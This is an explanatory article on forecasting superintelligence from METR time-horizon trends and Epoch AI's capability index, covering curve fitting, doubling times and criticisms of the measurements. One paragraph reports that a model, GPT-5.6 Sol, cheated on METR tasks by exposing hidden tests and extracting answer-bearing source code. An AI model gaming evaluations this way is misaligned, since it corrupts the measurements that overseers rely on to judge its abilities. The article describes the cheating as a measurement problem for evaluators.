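# Forecasting superintelligence from recent AI capability trends

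## What is being forecast and how a trend is extrapolated

Superintelligence is AI that does nearly every intellectual task better than the best human experts. It doesn't exist yet, and many forecasts of when it will are made by extrapolating trends. An analyst plots a measure of what AI systems can do against each system's release date, fits a curve, and extends it to find when it crosses a chosen threshold.

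The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. Models such as OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The best models have since become too capable for the test, and METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

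People draw very different conclusions from such charts. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the popular extrapolations badly overstate what AI does in actual work.

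### Five milestones

Part of the disagreement over dates is about which event the date belongs to.

The milestone that the trend charts measure most directly is an AI that finishes long tasks alone. METR expresses this as a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI will succeed half the time (the 50% horizon) or four times in five (the 80% horizon). The AI itself usually needs far less time than the human. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do an employee's working day, because METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require no prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares the level to that of a new hire or a freelancer. Most of the tasks also involve software, and horizons for other work can be much shorter. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one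 researcher put the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about two minutes.

Automating AI research takes more than the ability to complete long tasks. Researchers write code, but they also choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project has separate milestones for coding and research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is one so useful that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A model can improve a lot on checkable tasks without reaching that point. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than the company's Fable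 5.1 on such tasks. METR still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

The next milestone is AI that can do all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project calls its version Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland and colleagues describe it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Only the second description amounts to superintelligence. An AI could meet the first and still be worse than the top experts, because most office jobs are done by people who are not the world's best at them.

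Writers define "superintelligence" differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves the word for AI "much better than the best humans" at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than TED-AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets a lower bar in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he counts an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence.

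Economic effects have no fixed place in this order. AI well short of superintelligence could displace a great deal of office work. A superintelligence could also exist inside one company for months before it affected any economic statistic, because other firms would have to buy it, reorganise around it and, in some trades, get permission to use it.

Two analysts can give different dates for "transformative AI" even when they expect the same events. Suppose both expect an AI company to be able to dispense with its human researchers in late 2027, AI to beat the top experts at virtually everything in 2029, and productivity figures to jump in 2032. If one applies the term to AI's effect on research and the other to its effect on the economy, they will answer 2027 and 2032, and a journalist may wrongly report a five-year disagreement. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts contain a smaller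 gap between milestones. All its forecasters thought SAR likely in 2027, but they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### Extrapolating with a doubling time

The simplest extrapolation assumes exponential growth, which is growth with a constant doubling time:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/d)

Here T0 is the value at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. If the best AI has a horizon of 2 hours and d is 7 months, the horizon will be 4 hours after 7 months, 8 hours after 14 and 32 hours after 28. Over a year it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor.

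Forecasters mostly run the formula backwards, to find the date at which a trend reaches some target:

t = d × log2(T/T0)

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 2 hours takes 6.4 doublings, which is about 45 months at 7 months each.

Misjudging the starting point, T0, by a factor of two moves the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time, d, changes the whole wait proportionally. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 data, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the 45-month wait falls to 23 months.

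Because time horizons grow exponentially, forecasters can work with crude measurements of individual models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That is a factor of 11, or about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. METR's January note therefore treats the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, as much more important than any one model's score. Extending that slope in a straight line on a logarithmic scale gave a one-month horizon in 2030.

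The same method can be applied to areas where AI is weaker. In the note, time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same pace, computer use is five to seven doublings behind, or three to four years. A large gap therefore need not invalidate a forecast, but slower growth in the weaker area would.

### Three curves that start out alike

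Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in superexponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. A logistic, or S-shaped, curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the table below, all three curves start at a horizon of 1 hour. The exponential doubles every 7 months. The superexponential first doubles in 7 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The logistic curve starts at very nearly the same pace as the exponential but has a ceiling of 100 hours.

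| Months | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 42 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 56 | 256 | 39,700 | 72 |

For nearly two years the curves differ by less than METR's usual measurement error, which is a factor of about two in each direction. By month 56 they reach six working weeks, twenty working years and less than two working weeks. In the superexponential column, the first n doublings take 7 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months. This total never exceeds 70, so the horizon passes every finite length before month 70.

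METR found that an exponential fits the record for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because growth has not slowed, and because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes this. Its statistical model separates the ability of base models from the ability that reasoning training adds, and gives each an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up. The first falls just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The second was predicted for soon after the paper appeared in February 2026, with a plateau to follow. According to the paper, the model's better fit is not a rigorous win, since it has more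 parameters. The plateau had not appeared in METR's November 2026 update, which found some capabilities still improving exponentially, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

There is a decent argument that the trend will instead bend upward. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point start growing superexponentially. METR's January note accepts this but points out that there is little data on when or how sharply the trend will bend. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the single parameter that governs the bend can move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to the same results and similarly finds that the forecast depends heavily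 on the curve, while the data provide little basis for choosing one. Choosing a curve means making a claim about what drives progress and whether it will last, and that claim needs its own support.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark cannot carry a long trend because of saturation: sooner or later the best systems pass nearly everything, and the test no longer tells them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Many models have taken several of the same tests, and the method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, uses these overlaps to estimate the capability C of every model together with the difficulty D and slope α of every benchmark:

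expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle test ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. The ECI scale has no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score can be interpreted only by comparison with other scores, and 150 does not mean "50% better than 100".

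When the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on a plot of the time horizon in hours. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This depends on the formula's assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. A different shape could fit the scores about as well and would change the gaps between models on the index.

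### Four questions for any forecast

Anyone who gets from one of these charts to a date for superintelligence has to answer four questions:

1. What did the researchers measure?
2. Which curve did the forecaster assume?
3. Does the measure carry over to real work?
4. What takes the argument from there to superintelligence?

Time horizons can mislead as a unit of measurement even when the data are sound. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings in time horizon may partly reflect a range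 of task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises.

The worry about real work arises because companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best where a program can check them. METR's tasks are mostly of that type. When METR graded agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

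Those are gaps at a single date, and a gap that stays constant only delays a forecast. Naam makes the more damaging claim that company data show a growing gap between benchmark forecasts and real work.

The last step, from the extrapolated trend to superintelligence, is usually the least visible on the chart. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds even to the full automation of coding, let alone to superintelligence. Forecasters with early dates rely on recursive self-improvement for this step, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Mowshowitz expects that whoever has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will quickly end up with top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) or more.

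To put a date on that loop, a forecaster needs to estimate uplift and acceleration, and a time horizon measures neither. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is an increase in the pace of AI progress itself. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Even uplift is hard to work out from a time horizon because, as METR explains in its January note, one would also have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. An AI that needs half as many human interventions may also fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work.

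## METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete

Each point on METR's chart is one AI model's time horizon, calculated from about a thousand attempts at a fixed set of tasks.

### From test runs to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 automatically scored tasks for the 2025 paper. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 are software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation is a 9-minute task. An 8-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip so that a tool for testing trades on past data runs 30 times faster.

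To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They got the same instructions as the AI and worked as fast as they could. The paper uses more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR counts only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long, while the ordinary average would be 2.5.

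Next the model attempts each task, six times in METR's current procedure and about eight times in the paper. It runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds back the results of its actions. It works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. METR turns each result into a pass or a fail. On the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR says its staff also review suspicious runs in case the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

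METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human t minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

This formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time instead of an estimate from AI scores. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the passes and fails. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 2^(−1.39/β).

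OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on METR's figures for it: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The second is 5.5 times shorter than the first, which implies a β of about 0.57. Those two numbers fix the whole curve:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
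| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It completes two-thirds of tasks that take a person one hour and a quarter of those that take a full working day. These rates are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

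To get error bars, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and runs and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For GPT-5, that range was 68 to 281 minutes.

Finally, METR plots the logarithms of successive leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. In the paper, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. The fitted line has a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

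METR trusts this slope more than any single point because the same errors affect every point. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, for example, every model's measured horizon will be too high, which raises the line without making it steeper.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A company can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than two hours to an AI with a two-hour horizon. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Extending the GPT-5 curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish such figures. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were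 broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at tasks it usually fails, even if it got no worse at any others.

To have a long horizon, an AI must complete tasks that cannot be split into independent short ones. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one.

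The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, while the tasks Kwa describes are all self-contained. He asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without any feedback. He says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involved interacting with a human. Forecasts that derive a date for superintelligence from a horizon of years or decades therefore depend on a quantity that METR has not defined.

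Kwa also sees little point in ranking models by small differences, because a lead of 10% or 20% over the previous best model is well within the noise.

### The readings from 2025 to mid-2026

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the tasks in the original suite. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which made only a small difference. The new suite gave the same long-run trend but a faster recent one.

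| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old readings for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days mostly because it remeasured old models on a new set of tasks. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimated doubling time by a fifth, which matters more than the latest model's exact score when forecasting a target several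 doublings away.

Both columns also show shorter doubling times for later starting dates. This is the main sign in METR's own data that progress has sped up. Epoch AI has separately tested for a speed-up using several measures.

The larger suite could measure new models precisely for only a few months. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reported in April that the model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers nearly 11 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The interval is so wide because the time horizon is the task length at which success drops to one half, and a model that passes nearly every task has too few failures to estimate that length precisely. The upper limit then depends on a handful of very long tasks and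 on whether a given resample includes them.

METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed to build much longer tasks. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted its warning about such long horizons the same day.

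In June METR ran Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish at least what the model could not do, but the tasks were too easy for that (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR judged the advance roughly on trend.

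Cheating made it difficult to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model submitted code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating runs, which is a source of uncertainty that statistical error bars don't include.

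### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision of METR's measure on November 20, 2026. It adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

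A horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, is about what the earlier measurements implied. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to 40 hours in August. But it is well ahead of the original forecast. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 2019–2025 trend and predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours in November 2026, so models would reach it in mid-2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even if the doubling time went back to seven months. So far the simple extrapolation has been too slow, at least for tasks that METR can score automatically.

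Results on the judgment tasks were different. Although METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America also quotes METR as rating recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. The quoted grades are METR's own words, so they deserve more weight than a headline summary. They are compatible with the staff's verdict if the bar is a minimum standard and a design must exceed it to be useful. On that reading, the models' designs improved in a year from clearly inadequate to barely acceptable, but are not yet useful to METR's researchers.

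In the other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably took the task from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

These results can't go on the same chart, because a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit and two grades a year apart don't give a doubling time. They are consistent with judgment improving as fast as coding and with it falling further behind. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse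 on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

### Criticisms of the measurement

The chart has been very influential, though it is based on only a few hundred tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Much of the criticism concerns the long tasks, which matter most for such extrapolations but which METR has measured least well.

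The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa replies that METR put quality before quantity and did the least work that would support a robust trend, because writing tasks and paying experts to do them is very expensive. He thinks this was fine for the paper, whose horizons range from seconds to hours, but concedes that the shortage of long tasks was becoming a problem for measuring newer models. METR responded by adding tasks in January and November 2026.

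METR had human times for 6 of the 14 longest tasks in the original suite but only 5 of the 31 longest in Time Horizon 1.1, and it estimated the rest. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen count 29% of all 228 tasks as relying on an expert's estimate because human attempts were missing or unusable. Kwa argues in defence that random errors in the times hardly affect the slope, since the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

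Errors that grow with task length are more serious, and Kwa says a colleague, Tom Cunningham, worries that they could have distorted METR's estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The horizon in Time Horizon 1.1 rose from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. If METR's estimates made tasks near the top of that range look twice as long as they are, one of those doublings would be spurious and the true doubling time would be nearly a fifth longer. That would weaken the case for a recent acceleration, but growth would still be exponential and rapid.

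Something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose human times are all estimates. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, understate the time an outsider would need, especially for the easy issues. That would exaggerate how much longer the hard issues take than the easy ones, making progress look faster.

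ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because people failed nearly half of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the paper. METR leaves those attempts out because, Kwa says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

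Another criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on either. This is decent evidence that progress isn't confined to the neatest problems, but it is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

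Kwa concedes that automatically scored tasks can overstate real-world ability, because AI companies train their models on the same kind of task. METR can avoid this only by building more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard. Code that passes a test may also be unfit for use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that the maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price ought to reflect the hours needed. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

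The people METR timed were also new to each task. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's work. METR therefore treats the horizon as that of a new hire or a freelancer. Measuring in maintainers' time instead would delay a forecast by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the current pace. The delay would grow as the horizon lengthens if knowing a project is a bigger advantage on longer work. That is plausible for projects that last months, but METR's set of code changes is too small to settle whether it happens.

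A more basic objection is that hours of human work are not an even scale of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts capability with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter. No measure of AI has that property, and the essay concludes that one cannot tell from such measures whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". The flat stretch Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks is an example of this unevenness. His curve, which allows for the flat stretch, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

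Kwa had already written that a more flexible curve would be preferable. METR kept the simple one partly so that people could understand it and partly because METR had too few tasks to fit a more complex one. Kwa defends human time as an intuitive unit that allows comparison over several orders of magnitude, but does not claim that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Fithian does not dispute the exponential growth in hours. METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line.

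## Epoch AI's test of whether progress has sped up

METR's doubling time is 197 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Either progress sped up, or the trend since 2024 looks steeper by chance because the data are noisy and cover a short period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests which explanation is right.

### Eight curves and four measures

The researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. They also built an index from the question-by-question results of several maths benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

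| Curve | What it means if y is the logarithm of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line: a + bt | The doubling time is constant |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | The horizon jumps once and the doubling time changes once |
| A line with at most one break, placed where the data suggest | The doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line: a + t(b + c ln t) | The doubling time shrinks, but less and less |
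| Quadratic: a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law: a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | The growth rate keeps rising, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential: a + be^(ct) | The growth rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola: a + b/(t0 − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve that fits the past well can still forecast badly. The quadratic includes the straight line as the special case c = 0, so it always fits past data at least as well, even if its extra bend only fits noise. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on data not used to fit it. For METR's horizon, the researchers fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024, predicted the horizons of later models and recorded the errors. They then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the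 process through the rest of the record. They decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data.

This tests each curve the way a forecaster would have to use it, without the later data. A bend that only fits noise will usually make a curve's next predictions worse, so the curve loses its advantage.

The test is modest because each curve starts from only four or five data points, and six months is short compared with the years over which people forecast superintelligence. Curves that differ little after six months can be far apart after five years. Epoch AI also chose its candidates in 2026, after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. A win for the two lines is therefore evidence that progress sped up,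 but not that anyone could have predicted the speedup.

### What sped up, and when

Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and the maths index. Across these three, using separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. If a horizon had been doubling every seven months, this faster rate would cut the doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

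The researchers repeated the test with the data prepared in four different ways, and the broad result held each time. In one version, they filled in the days between releases before comparing the curves, because a company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster.

Epoch AI could not establish the shape of the speed-up, because several other faster-than-linear curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. Two straight lines would mean that progress moved to a faster pace in 2024 and has stayed there, while a hyperbola would mean that progress is still speeding up and will rise without limit. Epoch AI's data could not separate these curves, so it does not show whether the 2024 speed-up is the start of an intelligence explosion.

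The size of the speedup is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, while the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October. The April date doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused the speedup, because OpenAI didn't release its first one, o1-preview, until September. Epoch AI accepts that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may have helped even before models wrote out long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, three months before o1-preview, was unusually good at software engineering for its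 time.

In a November 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that when the ECI is split by company, the 2024 break comes from OpenAI's models, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and Anthropic's later step should not be read as the second stage of a compounding process. The data for single companies are sparse, as nostalgebraist says, so this is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate a curve drawn through the two breaks.

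Epoch AI cautions that the three measures showing a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these areas, and computers can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked automatically, and none of the four measures would show the difference.

### The exception

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. In one task, a model gets 1,000 sets of 512 points and must write a program that learns which of five shapes is hidden among the noise in each set. The program must run within two minutes, and the model has five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models to work under such constraints, which would explain why progress on the benchmark did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI also has only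 about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

Although WeirdML showed no break, progress on it seems to have been fast all along. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the results into time horizons and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. That is faster than METR's long-run trend and close to the 4.3 months METR found for models since 2023. The horizon on WeirdML rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

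The estimate's weakness is that nobody timed any humans. Four language models guessed how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on the 17 tasks, and their guesses sometimes differed more than tenfold. The creator's own guesses for three tasks were three to eight times lower. Calibrating to the creator's guesses lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The horizons in hours are therefore too unreliable to be of much use, but the doubling time is less sensitive to the guesses.

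GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon when the pass mark was 90% or 95% than when it was 25% or 50%, which is a problem for time horizons in general. If the time a human needs were all that made a task hard for AI, the pass mark would make no difference. The creator suggests that two tasks may take a person the same time, but if one needs a brilliant insight and the other only a lot of routine code, AI has a big advantage on the second. Errors in the guessed times may also have contributed to the result.

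### From a doubling time to a date

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If growth is exponential, a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) is log2(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away, and a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away.

Three doubling times are in common use: 7 months from METR's original paper, 4.3 months from its larger suite for models since 2023, and 3.6 months for the recent pace. The ranges in the table come from starting at each end of METR's 95% interval for the same model, 66 hours and 5.3 hours.

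| Doubling time | Work-month | Range | Work-year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | May 2028 | Nov 2026 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Feb 2031 |
| 4.3 months | June 2027 | Aug 2026 – Nov 2027 | Oct 2028 | Nov 2027 – Mar 2029 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | July 2026 – Aug 2027 | May 2028 | Aug 2027 – Sept 2028 |

On the fast trend, AI would reach work-year tasks in the same month that it would reach work-month tasks on the slow trend. The choice of trend moves the date for work-year tasks by 25 months. The measurement error for a single model is 3.6 doublings, which moves that date by about 25 months on the slow trend, where each doubling takes 7 months, and by 13 months on the fast trend, where each takes 3.6 months.

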